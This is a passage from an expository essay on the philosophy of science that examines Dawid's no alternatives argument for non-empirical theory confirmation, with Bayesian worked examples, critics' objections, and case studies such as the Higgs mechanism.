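The failed search raises the theory's probability from 0.34 to about 0.47, so the theory is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The formula from the proof gives the same rise. There is only one pair of numbers to consider, so Δ = 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.084, and the rise is 0.084 / 0.65 ≈ 0.13.

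If the search had succeeded, the physicist would have known there were nine rivals, and the probability of her theory would have dropped to 0.1. The search could therefore have counted against the theory, although it involved no experiment on anything the theory describes.

The failure also raises her probability that the search was hard from 0.5 to about 0.72, because a hard search is more likely to fail. How much support this leaves for the theory in realistic cases is disputed. Tushar Menon has argued that the support is significant only if one starts from implausible probabilities for the number of rivals. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* denies this.

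The figure for nine rivals is 0.1 because there are then ten theories in all, and someone who sees no reason to prefer any of them will give each the same chance. Hartmann calls this rule a natural choice, but the theorem does not depend on it. The rule would make a theory without rivals certain to be adequate, but the example uses 0.9, which leaves a chance of 0.1 that no adequate theory meets the constraints.

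### Infinitely many rivals

Theorem 2 extends the result to people who take seriously the sceptic's claim that infinitely many theories always fit a finite body of data. A1 to A5 must still hold, and A3 and A4 must also cover the infinite case, so that neither a failed search nor an adequate theory is more likely with infinitely many rivals than with any finite number. A failed search then still confirms the theory. A5 must still hold for some pair of finite numbers, so P(Y = ∞) must be below 1.

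For example, suppose that someone is 90 per cent sure that there are infinitely many rivals, in which case she thinks the theory has no chance of being adequate. She divides the remaining 10 per cent as the physicist did, with 0.03 for no rivals and 0.07 for nine. A search among infinitely many rivals fails as often, in her view, as a search among nine. Her probability for the theory begins at 0.034, and after the failed search it is

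(0.03 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.5) = 0.0305 / 0.515 ≈ 0.059.

She has to move, but she still thinks that the theory is almost certainly wrong.

As Dardashti and Hartmann point out, a person who is certain of any particular number of rivals, such as exactly nine, learns nothing from the search. Dawid and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that only a "dogmatic skeptic", who is completely certain that the number is infinite, can deny that the argument is valid. Others may reject A4 or one of the independence assumptions. But the theorem does show that a failed search isn't worthless merely because there might be infinitely many rivals.

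Hartmann suggests further replies to someone who insists on certainty. Of the infinitely many theories that fit the data, the constraints may leave only finitely many that are acceptable. Or the familiar underdetermination arguments may show only that there could be infinitely many rivals. He also cites Dawid's meta-inductive argument, which is based on the track record of similar theories.

Dawid and colleagues also studied the expected number of rivals, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. In the physicist's case, it falls from 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 to about 4.8 after the failed search. A person's expected number can be infinite even if she is certain that the number of rivals is finite and 99 per cent sure that it is at most ten. This happens if she spreads the last 1 per cent over larger numbers k in proportion to 1/k². Evidence can make an infinite expected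 number finite if the probability of the evidence given k rivals shrinks fast enough as k grows, for example as 1/k. But no evidence can make a finite expected number infinite, because learning evidence E can multiply the probability of each number by at most 1/P(E).

The authors take this asymmetry to support the suspicion that evidence usually lowers the expected number of rivals, but that doesn't seem to follow. The result rules out only a jump from finite to infinite, so the expected number could still rise a lot. When the physicist's search succeeds, for instance, hers rises from 6.3 to 9.

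### Does a theory gain from having fewer rivals?

A critic can accept every step of the proof and still reject assumptions A4 and A5. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, objects that these assumptions beg the question against empiricists, who think that only empirical evidence can confirm a theory. A theory does not usually predict how many rivals it has, so an empiricist will want to know why that number should affect the theory's probability.

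Dawid and colleagues answer that scientists are imperfect at selecting the right theory, so they are more likely to have selected it if there are few to choose from. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists work out a particular theory and come to believe it for reasons, rather than picking one at random, so it would be odd to give it the same probability as hypotheses nobody has thought of. If scientists' choice of the theory is supposed to count in its favour, the argument relies on their authority, which is itself non-empirical evidence.

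He is right that the laws of probability do not force anyone to accept A4. But as Dawid argued, people who rely on the next prediction of a well-tested theory must already believe that few serious rivals fit the same tests and predict something else. If an empiricist accepts that a tested theory's prospects depend on the number of its rivals, she needs a reason to deny this for untested theories. She can also accept A4 and still think her own theory far better than an average rival, as long as she does not think its chances improve as the number of rivals grows.

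Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample, in which a theory becomes less likely when a rival is ruled out. Exactly one of ten hypotheses is right, and each has a probability of 0.1. A background hypothesis is true if any of the first five is right, so its probability is 0.5. Then new data rule out the first hypothesis. Ordinary Bayesian updating raises each of the other nine to 1/9, or about 0.111, and lowers the background hypothesis to 4/9. Van Basshuysen treats this drop as further evidence against the second to fifth hypotheses and updates again, which lowers each of them to about 0.099, below their original 0.1.

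This counts the same evidence twice. The background hypothesis fell to 4/9 only because the first hypothesis was ruled out, and the four hypotheses that still support it already have a combined probability of 4 × 1/9 = 4/9. The fall provides no new evidence, so all nine remaining hypotheses should stay at 1/9, as A4 suggests.

A better reason to worry about A4 is that the constraints may be too strict. Dardashti and Hartmann say that the argument assumes at least one theory is adequate, and they call this assumption innocuous. It is innocuous if it means that some correct theory exists, but the model counts only theories that satisfy the constraints. Constraints that are too strict exclude the right theory along with many wrong ones, so a complete absence of rivals may be a sign that the constraints are mistaken.

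Suppose we change one number in the physicist's table. She now thinks that if there are no rivals, the constraints are probably wrong, so her theory has only a 0.05 chance of being adequate. This is lower than its 0.1 chance if there are nine rivals, so A4 fails. Before the search, the theory's probability is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.085. After the failed search, it falls to (0.015 + 0.035) / 0.65 ≈ 0.077, so the failure to find a rival counts slightly against the theory.

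Hartmann discusses an opposite case, in which a failed search counts against a claim. Some atheists argue that because they have found no good argument for the existence of God, they have a reason to think there is no God. Here Y is the number of good arguments that exist, and the more there are, the more likely it is that God exists. The first bracket in the formula changes sign while the second does not, so the failed search lowers the probability that God exists. Whether a failed search supports or undermines a claim therefore depends on what the person believes about the things searched for, and the theorem does not determine those beliefs.

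### What counts as one theory

The argument also depends on counting theories with identical predictions as one, as Dawid and colleagues do. Under this rule, Bohm's hidden-variable theory is not a rival to standard quantum mechanics so long as it predicts the same results. Without the rule, the probability of infinitely many rivals, P(Y = ∞), would be 1, and Theorem 2 would no longer apply.

They also count versions of a theory that differ only in the values of their parameters as one theory. The simplest form of the Higgs model, which explains how certain particles get their mass, allowed the Higgs particle to have many different masses, but they treat it as a single theory. Changing a number is easy, they say, whereas inventing a new mechanism is much harder. If every new number produced a rival theory, a search for rivals would never fail, so a failed search could not be used to support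 a theory.

Scientists often make the argument at the level of general principles. Physicists proposed the Higgs mechanism in 1964 and detected the Higgs particle only in 2012. From the 1980s, most were confident that only a mechanism of this general kind could account for the data. They did not claim to know whether it involved one field or several, or whether the fields were elementary or made of something else. According to Dawid and colleagues, physicists therefore expected to find some version of the mechanism at the Large Hadron Collider, but did not particularly trust any specific model.

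This is the right way to use the argument, since F can be true at one level and false at another. Nobody had found an alternative to the mechanism, although each model of it had known alternatives. Even where F holds, the support for a general principle is divided among its versions, so each version gains only a little. If a principle's probability rises from 0.34 to 0.47 and it has ten equally likely, mutually exclusive versions, the probability of each version rises from 0.034 to 0.047. A string theorist who says that string theory has no alternative likewise has to say whether she means the general framework or a particular version that describes our universe.

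People may also disagree about whether F is true. Hartmann notes that an argument of this kind convinces only those who agree on the data and the constraints, and that supporters of loop quantum gravity accept different constraints from string theorists. Dardashti and Hartmann add that the absence of known rivals is evidence about the number of rivals only if scientists have explored the possibilities. They think physicists who want to use the argument may have to change how they work and deliberately develop more alternatives, which is not common practice.

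### If difficulty and the number of rivals are connected

A2, the assumption that a problem's difficulty is independent of the number of rival theories, is less obvious than Dawid and colleagues suggest. Strict constraints may make a problem hard while allowing few solutions. In other fields, poor data may fail to rule out many theories while making each of them hard to work out. Frederik Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general form of the main theorem that does not need A2. He also examined some of the other assumptions and the limitations of the formal model.

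One cannot simply delete A2 and leave the other four assumptions as they are. Suppose that a theory has either one rival or nine, with equal probability, and that its chance of being adequate is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Suppose also that problems with one rival are always easy and problems with nine are always hard, so that the search fails with probability 0.5 if there is one rival and 0.9 if there are nine. At any fixed difficulty, more rivals can still make a failed search less likely, as A3 requires. But the theory's probability starts at 0.3, and after a failed search it is

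(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.17 / 0.70 ≈ 0.24.

The search probably failed because the problem was hard, hard problems have many rivals, and a theory with many rivals is probably wrong.

The argument works if the chance of a failed search, averaged over the difficulties that go with each number of rivals, never rises as the number of rivals grows and falls somewhere that matters to the theory. Strict constraints that make problems hard and rivals few can even strengthen the inference, since a search is then especially likely to fail when there is little to find. Anyone applying the argument to a real case therefore needs to know something about the searchers as well as the search. According to Hartmann, one needs evidence that scientists would have found an alternative if there had been one.

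## Why the support from a failed search may be small

Dawid and colleagues concede that the no alternatives argument on its own will rarely provide strong support, because a search for alternatives can also fail when the problem is too hard. Critics go further and argue that the support may be negligible, or that nobody is obliged to accept that there is any.

### A failed search also suggests that the problem is hard

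In the example of the physicist whose theory has either no rivals or nine, the failed search raises the probability of the theory from 0.34 to about 0.47, an increase of 38 per cent. It also raises the probability that the search was hard from 0.5 to about 0.72, an increase of 43 per cent. If we measure support by the ratio of the new probability to the old, the failure is therefore slightly better evidence of a hard problem than of a good theory.

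For any level of difficulty j, this ratio is

P(D = j | F) / P(D = j) = P(F | D = j) / P(F).

Under assumption A3, greater difficulty never makes a failed search less likely, so the ratio never falls as j rises. A failure typically confirms that the problem is very difficult and disconfirms that it is easy. Dawid and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on the argument should also show that the failure confirms the theory more than it confirms the claim that the problem is too complicated for current science. They admit that this is hard to show in general, because it depends on the person's probabilities and measure of confirmation.

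This comparison matters less than they suggest, because the two claims can both be true. A very hard problem may have only one solution. Someone deciding whether to believe the theory needs to know how probable it is after the search, and this depends on how likely the search was to miss rivals that exist:

| What the physicist knows about the search | Chance of missing all nine rivals | Probability of the theory after the failure |
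|---|---|---|
| It was easy | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| It was equally likely to be easy or hard | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| It was hard | 0.9 | 0.36 |

If the easy search fails, the theory's probability rises from 0.34 to (0.27 + 0.07 × 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.277 / 0.37 ≈ 0.75. Failure of the hard search raises it only to 0.36, because that search would probably have failed even if there were alternatives to find.

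The years that scientists spend on a search matter only if they reduce the chance of missing a rival. A month spent checking a short and complete list could therefore provide much more support than twenty years of work with methods that could not have found one. The engineer at the chemical plant could measure her team's ability by giving them an old control problem with several known solutions and counting how many they find. Physicists would find this harder to do with fundamental theories, since everyone in the field already knows the solutions to the old problems.

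A theorist therefore also can't easily claim both that her problem is extraordinarily hard and that the lack of rivals is impressive, unless the problem is hard because its constraints are strict. If it is hard because the mathematics is beyond everyone, we would expect the search for a second solution to fail.

Dawid later pointed out that if an observer starts out thinking it very likely that many rivals exist, and quite likely that scientists would miss them, the observer will mostly conclude from a failed search that the scientists fell short. His remedy is to look at how similar theories have done in experiments, since a shortage of clever scientists would not explain a run of successful predictions.

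### Some support is not the same as useful support

The main theorem about the no alternatives argument shows that P(T|F) is greater than P(T), but not by how much. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objected that Dawid's programme needs non-negligible confirmation, which the theorem cannot guarantee. He concluded that the formal version of the argument cannot have the central role Dawid wanted for it.

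To see the problem, suppose that a second physicist agrees with the first about everything except the chance that the theory has no rivals, which she puts at 0.01 instead of 0.3. Then

P(T) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108

P(F) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

P(T|F) = (0.009 + 0.099 × 0.5) / 0.505 ≈ 0.116.

All five assumptions of the theorem hold and the failed search confirms the theory, but the second physicist has learned almost nothing. Even if she knew that the search was easy, her probability would rise only to about 0.17. To reach 0.5, she would need a search with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of missing nine rivals. The first physicist is already close to 0.5. After a failed search of unknown difficulty, anyone who gives "no rivals" more than a one-third chance will conclude that the theory is probably adequate.

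The same failed search also widens the gap between the two physicists' probabilities for the theory, from 0.23 to 0.35. Dawid and colleagues knew that people with different starting points would disagree about the argument's strength, and they called this "an unfortunate situation" for a science that aims at agreement.

Menon argues that the initial probabilities that would make the argument significant are gerrymandered. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid replies that they are plausible in a successful research field. This is reasonable for some fields. A physicist whose colleagues have often found theories that later passed their tests has some reason to start nearer to 0.3 than to 0.01. But then most of the support comes from the field's record, and in a field with no such record, Dawid's reply gives no reason to start high.

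The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. Dawid holds that none of his three arguments can establish significant confirmation on its own. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, agrees and points out that many theories in the history of science once seemed to have no alternatives and turned out to be wrong. Dawid and colleagues are still right that the support can be large in principle, as the easy search in the first physicist's case shows.

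### Expecting infinitely many rivals while being nearly sure of few

Much depends on what a person initially believes about the number of rivals, and the expected number can be a poor summary of those beliefs. It can be infinite even for someone who is certain that the number of rivals is finite and nearly certain that it is small. Proposition 1 in the paper by Dawid and colleagues shows that this can happen when she gives probability 1 − ε to there being at most N rivals, for any whole number N and any positive ε up to 1.

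To prove it, suppose she gives a probability of C/k² to each number k above N. The sum of 1/k² is finite, so some value of C makes these probabilities add up to ε. But their contribution to the expected number is the sum of k × C/k², which is C times the sum of 1/k, which grows without limit.

The expected number grows very slowly, however. If N is 10 and ε is 0.01, then C is about 0.105. The numbers from 11 to a million together add only about 1.2 to the expected number, and each further tenfold increase in the range adds about 0.24. The expected number becomes infinite only because of very large numbers that the person considers very unlikely. She thinks the chance of more than a million rivals is about one in ten million.

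Dawid and colleagues see a "strong epistemic tension" because the person's best guess is that the number of rivals is indefinitely large, although she rules out an infinite number. They compare it to the St Petersburg game, a gamble in which the expected winnings are infinite but a player nearly always wins little. The tension seems mild, since nothing forces her to use the expected number of rivals as her best guess. The theory's probability depends on how likely each number of rivals is and how likely the theory is to be adequate given that number. If she assigns a probability of 0.99 to there being no rivals, and 0.9 to the theory being adequate in that case, its overall probability is at least 0.89, even if the expected number of rivals is infinite.

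Conversely, the expected number of rivals can fall a long way without making the theory much more probable. Someone who thinks there are either a thousand rivals or two million, with equal probability, expects about a million. Evidence that makes the smaller number three times as likely as the larger halves the expected number. But if she thinks her theory and each rival equally likely, the chance that hers is right is still below one in a thousand.

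### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Menon accepts that a failed search provides some confirmation and asks how much. Van Basshuysen denies that an empiricist has to accept any, because she need not grant assumptions A4 and A5, under which a theory's chances fall as the number of its rivals rises. Scientists may reason this way, but he considers that a matter of psychology that does not show they should. Apart from the scientists' authority, the only justification he can find is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities where there is no reason to prefer one possibility to another, and he thinks it does not apply here. He also warns that Bayesian networks make it easy to hide questionable assumptions, such as the one represented here by a single arrow from the number of rivals to the theory.

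Van Basshuysen's empiricist is a counterexample to the claim that only a "dogmatic skeptic" about infinity can resist the argument. Suppose she is certain that there are at most nine rivals, and thinks the theory has a 0.34 chance of being adequate whatever their number. Then tᵢ − tₖ is zero for every pair of numbers, so every term in the formula for Δ is zero and the failed search leaves her probability at 0.34. She can hold these beliefs without being dogmatic about infinity or violating any law of probability.

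But her position has a drawback that van Basshuysen doesn't discuss. Rivals in the model make different predictions by definition, so at most one of the theories can be adequate. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that some theory meeting the constraints is adequate, however many such theories there are. Suppose also that she would give her own theory a 0.6 chance even if it had nine rivals, leaving 0.3 for the nine together. If it has no rivals, it is the only theory that meets the constraints, so she must give it the whole 0.9. Its probability has gone up because it has fewer rivals, and she has used neither the principle of indifference nor anyone's authority. With the first physicist's other numbers, a failed search then raises the theory's probability from 0.69 to about 0.74.

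To avoid this result, she must say either that the rivals have no chance of being true, or that the constraints are more likely to be mistaken if few theories satisfy them. The second is a serious possibility, since constraints can be too strict, but it depends on the constraints, and an empiricist has no special reason to believe it in every case. So van Basshuysen refutes the claim that only dogmatists can resist the argument, but his charge of circularity is too strong, because many empiricists will already hold beliefs that imply the disputed assumptions.

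### Unconceived alternatives

An empiricist who grants all this can still object that scientists are bad at thinking of rivals. Wolf calls unconceived alternatives the argument's "obvious vulnerability". The model includes them in Y, so the disagreement is about how likely it is that such rivals exist and that a search would have missed them.

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford thinks we can answer this question by looking at history. In *Exceeding our grasp* (2006), he discusses nineteenth-century theories of heredity by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Darwin supposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and shape the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin did not conceive of the alternative that parents and children resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Later scientists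 took it seriously, and it fitted the evidence Darwin had.

Stanford infers from such cases that scientists have typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their best theories, and that scientists today are probably in the same position. We should therefore distrust a theory to the extent that we believe it only because we have ruled out the others. In a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he says that human faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the space of serious theoretical possibilities.

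Stanford provides historical evidence for two claims. First, searches often miss rivals that exist, so the physicist should treat her search as a hard one. The probability of her theory then rises only from 0.34 to 0.36. Second, successful theories have usually had rivals, so she should start with a lower probability that there are none. If she accepts both claims, and uses 0.01 for the probability of no rivals and 0.9 for the chance of missing nine rivals, the probability of her theory rises from 0.108 to about 0.109.

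How far this applies to a given case depends on how similar the case is to the historical ones. Darwin presented his theory as a provisional hypothesis, and no community of specialists had spent decades looking for other theories that met an agreed list of constraints. His failure to think of an alternative is good evidence that scientists overlook possibilities early in a field's development, but weaker evidence that a long and deliberate search would overlook them too. Anyone using this reply still has to produce cases in which such a search found an alternative, or in which it found none and the theory then passed empirical tests.

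### The best of a bad lot

In his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, the empiricist philosopher van Fraassen had raised a more general objection to inference to the best explanation, in which someone compares the available explanations of some facts and concludes that the best one is true. He argued that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. To think it more likely true than false, one must already think that the truth is probably among the available explanations, and comparing them with each other cannot show this.

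This argument has a bold version and a cautious one. *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection* (2021) reconstructs it with the premise that the true hypothesis is always more likely to be among those that nobody has formulated, which would be very hard to establish for the whole of science. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), by Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, needs only a much weaker premise. It says that people who use the inference assume "privilege", meaning that scientists are somehow predisposed to include the right hypothesis among those they consider. Stathis Psillos, who defends the inference, had challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the hypotheses considered. The paper replies that van Fraassen does not need to show this and can simply ask for a reason to believe that the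 truth lies among them.

The no alternatives argument is meant to provide such a reason. The lot contains one theory, and the failure to find a second is supposed to be evidence that there is nothing better outside it. Dawid and colleagues suggest that inference to the best explanation is sometimes really a no alternatives argument, when "the best explanation" means the only satisfactory one. But the reason is only as good as the search, and a person who starts with the second physicist's probabilities will rightly find it unconvincing.

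Other defenders of the inference deny that they owe van Fraassen a reason of this kind. Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that if the objection were a serious problem for inference to the best explanation, it would be one for every form of inference. He thinks critics fault the inference for failing to do something it was never meant to do. One might compare a valid deduction, which can lead to a false conclusion if a premise is false. This may show that the form of inference isn't at fault, but it doesn't help the physicist, who wants to know whether her own lot is a bad one.

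Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, changes the rule instead. He allows people to infer the best explanation only if they already have certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations. They can therefore use the inference only relatively late in an inquiry, when they know a good deal about the subject. This seems a sensible compromise, since mature fields can keep using the inference but the founders of a new field cannot. The dispute over an untested theory then becomes whether the inquiry is late enough, and forty years of theoretical work may or may not count.

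Psillos and Peter Lipton reply that scientists do not choose from a random collection of hypotheses, because well-tested background theories guide them towards plausible candidates. This is a good reply when a doctor is diagnosing a common disease, but it is weaker in fundamental physics, where the new theory may have to contradict the background theories that guided the search.

Claiming only that a theory is viable, without claiming that it is true, does not help either. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* points out that many antirealists, who do not believe that science reveals the truth about unobservable things, should be just as concerned about bad lots as realists are. An unconceived rival that makes different predictions threatens a theory's viability as much as its truth.

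### Do tested theories face the same problem?

Dawid's broadest reply to these objections is that trusting a tested theory's next prediction also assumes the theory has few rivals. Past tests cannot by themselves justify that assumption, because they also support any unconceived rival that predicts the same data. However many tests a theory has passed, its prediction for the next experiment has only a 0.1 chance of being right if nine such rivals exist, all ten theories are equally likely, and each predicts a different result.

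Physicists do rely on such predictions. After discovering the Higgs particle in 2012, they included its effects in calculations of other particle collisions, even those with too little energy to produce one. They use these calculations to predict what they should see if there are no further new particles, so they can't look for new particles without trusting the calculations. Since this trust seems justified, Dawid concludes that scientists must sometimes be justified in believing that a theory has few rivals. He is right, and his argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that unconceived alternatives make every such belief unreasonable.

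A failed search for alternatives does not support a theory as well as a successful test does, and Dawid's own account of empirical confirmation explains why. An experiment that confirms a theory's prediction refutes every theory that predicted something else, including those that nobody has conceived. If a theory has nine unconceived rivals, all as probable as it is, and eight of them are refuted when its prediction comes true, its probability rises from 1/10 to 1/2. No one has to know what the eight rivals were, or how good scientists are at thinking of alternatives. A failed search refutes none of the nine and can only make it less likely that they exist, by an amount that depends on how probable it was that the searchers would have found them.

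## What past success and unexpected explanations add

A physicist who initially sees only a 0.01 chance that her theory has no rivals learns almost nothing from a failed search for them. She could justify a higher starting figure if similar theories in her field had usually passed their tests. Dawid calls this inference the meta-inductive argument. Another of his arguments supports theories that explain things they were not built to explain. He thinks non-empirical confirmation can be significant only when at least two of the three arguments, including the one from a failed search for rivals, work together.

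### Learning about rivals from a field's record

In Dawid's version of the meta-inductive argument, a new theory that meets certain conditions is more likely to be viable because earlier theories in the field that met them tended to be viable. He reasons that if many theories had usually fitted the data, scientists would mostly have picked wrong ones, so a run of successes suggests that there were usually few rivals.

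Suppose that the physicist gives a theory a 0.9 chance of being adequate if it has no rivals and a 0.1 chance if it has nine. Her field has solved two earlier problems, and both theories later passed their tests. She is sure that the old problems and the new one all have the same number of rivals. Two successes have a probability of 0.9² = 0.81 if there are no rivals and 0.1² = 0.01 if there are nine, so her probability for "no rivals" becomes

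(0.01 × 0.81) / (0.01 × 0.81 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0081 / 0.0180 = 0.45.

This raises the probability of her own theory from 0.108 to 0.46 before she considers the search. A failed search of unknown difficulty then raises it to about 0.60, but would have raised it only to 0.116 without the record.

These figures depend heavily on her assumption that the problems are alike. If she gives that assumption only an even chance of being true, and otherwise keeps her old figure of 0.01, she ends at about 0.40.

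Scientists may also have succeeded because they are good at choosing among many rivals. Their record would still support the new theory, provided that they are as good at choosing now as they were then. But a failed search for rivals would add little support, because the number of rivals would no longer matter much.

Some critics object that the argument counts the same successes twice. A theory that replaces an older one has to reproduce everything the older one got right, so those results already belong to its ordinary evidence. Wolf reports Dawid's reply that the argument uses the research programme's record of repeatedly producing successful theories, which neither the old theory nor the new one predicts. This seems right. Every serious rival to the new theory must also reproduce the old results, so those results cannot favour it over its rivals. How often earlier theories survived new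 tests is separate evidence about how many rivals to expect.

### Explaining more than a theory was built to explain

The unexpected explanation argument applies when physicists develop a theory to solve one problem and then find that it solves others. Wolf repeats Dawid's example of gauge symmetries, which allow certain quantities to vary independently at every point in space and time without changing the physics. Physicists introduced these symmetries to get rid of infinities in their calculations, then found that they also provided a framework for deriving the whole range of elementary particles.

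Dawid uses a counting argument to link unexpected explanations to the number of rival theories. Suppose a field has twelve open problems and only three theories are possible, which between them solve all twelve. They must solve at least four each on average, so a theory built for one problem will probably solve others. If a hundred theories were possible, we would have no reason to expect this. If only one were possible, it would have to solve all twelve.

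It is harder to argue in the other direction, from unexpected explanations to few theories. A hundred theories could each solve four problems if the problems were so closely connected that solving one nearly solved the rest. Dawid accepts that unexpected explanations may come from such connections and not from the particular theory's merit. Oriti (2017), a physicist who works on quantum gravity, argues in *No alternative to proliferation* that the only way to find out is to develop other theories that share the general principle and see whether they explain as much. He also insists that the argument has no value until the theory has succeeded at the task it was built for.

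A known rival can completely defeat an appeal to unexpected explanations. Stars far from the centre of a galaxy orbit faster than the visible matter can account for, and most cosmologists infer that unseen dark matter exists. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the laws of motion instead, a theory called Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND. In *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment*, De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) reconstruct its supporters' case as a set of non-empirical arguments, and reject the appeal to unexpected explanations because MOND has a known alternative, dark matter. This makes sense if such explanations are supposed to support a theory by suggesting that it has few rivals.

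Scientists may also use unexpected explanations only to argue that a theory is worth working on. In *Non-Empirical Physics from a Historical Perspective*, Ruiz de Olano, Dawid and McCoy describe a theory of the strong nuclear force that J. J. Sakurai proposed in 1960. Experimenters had plenty of data, but the mathematics was so undeveloped that Sakurai could hardly extract any predictions to compare with the data. He pointed instead to things the theory had unexpectedly explained. Ruiz de Olano argues that Sakurai did this to persuade other physicists to develop the theory, not to show that it was empirically accurate.

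### Why one argument is not enough

Dawid thinks a doubter can easily answer each argument on its own. A search for alternatives may fail because the searchers were not good enough, a field's record may be irrelevant because the new theory differs from the old ones, and unexpected explanations may reflect a link between the problems.

The arguments can support one another because they all bear on the hypothesis that few rival theories fit the data. A good record of past success answers the doubt about whether physicists are able to find rivals. The search for rivals also helps determine which past theories belong in that record, since a new theory with no known rivals is best compared with past theories that also had none. Unexpected explanations become important when the new theory is much harder than its predecessors, because physicists may no longer be able to judge what alternatives are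 possible. If the theory keeps explaining things they didn't expect it to, they probably still understand the subject fairly well.

Repeated success under similar constraints would also be evidence that the current constraints are not too strict. Searching within the current constraints would not reveal that problem.

Dawid concludes that significant non-empirical confirmation requires empirical confirmation somewhere else in the research field. He compares non-empirical confirmation to testimony. Looking for oneself is the best way to check a report, but a dense web of reliable witnesses can justify belief, and we learn how reliable witnesses are by observation. He says that if a certain kind of non-empirical argument had succeeded every time for many generations, it would be irrational not to rely on it.

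### Dawid's three conditions

Dawid wants non-empirical arguments to resemble empirical confirmation as closely as possible, and he sets three conditions for an argument that could become significant:

- Its evidence is an observation about the external world, and not merely about scientists and the theories they have developed.
- Some further hypothesis makes that evidence more likely, and the theory is more likely to be viable if the hypothesis is true.
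- It applies only to theories that make empirical predictions, or will make them once scientists understand them well enough.

The first condition is awkwardly worded, because a failed search for rivals is itself an observation about scientists. Dawid seems to mean that facts about how research turned out are acceptable, since they could have been different, but that features anyone can see by examining the theory are not. In all three of his own arguments, the further hypothesis is that the theory has few rivals, and he meets the third condition by defining confirmation in terms of viability.

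Beauty and gut feeling fail the first condition, because a physicist who relies on them has examined only the theory or herself.

One could try to repair the argument from beauty with a meta-induction, by showing that beautiful theories have succeeded unusually often. Einstein reasoned roughly this way in 1933, when he wrote to his collaborator Walther Mayer that one should look for the most natural mathematical structures because doing so had brought success with gravitation. He spent many years seeking a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, usually without concrete empirical input, and the search led to no observable predictions. Van Dongen (2021) recounts in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* that Einstein also announced in 1933 that his simplest equations helped explain why the electron and the proton have opposite charges and different masses, but this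 result proved spurious.

Einstein was also generalising from a single success, general relativity. Van Dongen thinks Einstein misremembered how he found the theory, giving too much credit to mathematics and too little to physical ideas. Norton, who has also studied this history, thinks Einstein's recollections are accurate.

Mathematical fertility comes closer to satisfying Dawid's conditions. The philosopher Dean Rickles has suggested that a theory deserves trust if it leads to new mathematics. Whether a theory does so is a fact about how research turned out, so the first condition is met, but Dawid knows of no hypothesis that would satisfy the second. The hypothesis that the world is complex, and that theories which describe it correctly are therefore mathematically rich, does not clearly work, because theories of an even more complex world, which would be false of ours, might be richer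 still. Nineteenth-century mathematicians probably learned a lot from studying spaces of many dimensions because they had gone beyond what seemed physically realistic. Dawid leaves open that someone may find a suitable hypothesis.

### The Higgs mechanism

The Higgs mechanism is the standard example of successful non-empirical reasoning. Wolf sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. Physicists needed quantum field theory to describe fast-moving particles at atomic scales and below.
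2. To calculate how particles interact, they needed theories in which they could remove the infinities.
3. Such theories have gauge symmetry.
4. Writing the masses of particles such as the electron directly into the equations destroys this symmetry, yet these particles have mass.

The Higgs mechanism solves the problem by adding a field that has a non-zero value even in empty space. Particles gain mass by interacting with this field, so the equations can keep their symmetry. The photon remains massless, as it should.

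The Higgs mechanism predicted at least one new particle and a pattern in how it interacts with itself and with matter, but not the particle's mass. In July 2012, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider announced a new particle about 133 times as heavy as a proton, and later measurements have so far agreed with the simplest version of the mechanism. People who trusted only the general mechanism were therefore right. Many theorists had hoped for a supersymmetric version, which requires several Higgs particles, but experimenters have not found the others.

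This is a real success for reasoning that ran ahead of direct evidence, but it is not typical. As Wolf emphasises, electrons and many other particles would have no mass in the standard model without the Higgs mechanism, which is plainly false. Much of the model's success before physicists detected the particle in 2012 therefore depended on the mechanism, and that success was close to ordinary empirical evidence for it. We can learn much less from this case about theories that the known data do not require.

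Wolf's other examples, from general relativity, have the same feature. The theory had passed tests within the solar system, and cosmologists extended it to distances more than fifteen orders of magnitude larger. In 1930 Arthur Eddington showed that Einstein's model of an unchanging universe was unstable, so anyone who trusted the theory at that scale had to expect the universe to expand or contract. The theory also implies gravitational waves, though physicists took decades to agree on this, and Einstein once wrote an unpublished paper arguing against them. Astronomers found indirect evidence for the waves in the 1970s in the shrinking orbit of a pair of stars, and physicists announced the first direct detection in 2016.

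Wolf acknowledges that he is stretching the meta-inductive argument, because Dawid meant it for new theories and not for further consequences of a tested one. He concludes that the argument is most convincing when the known data and well-tested theories would be inconsistent without the new idea.

### Atoms before direct evidence

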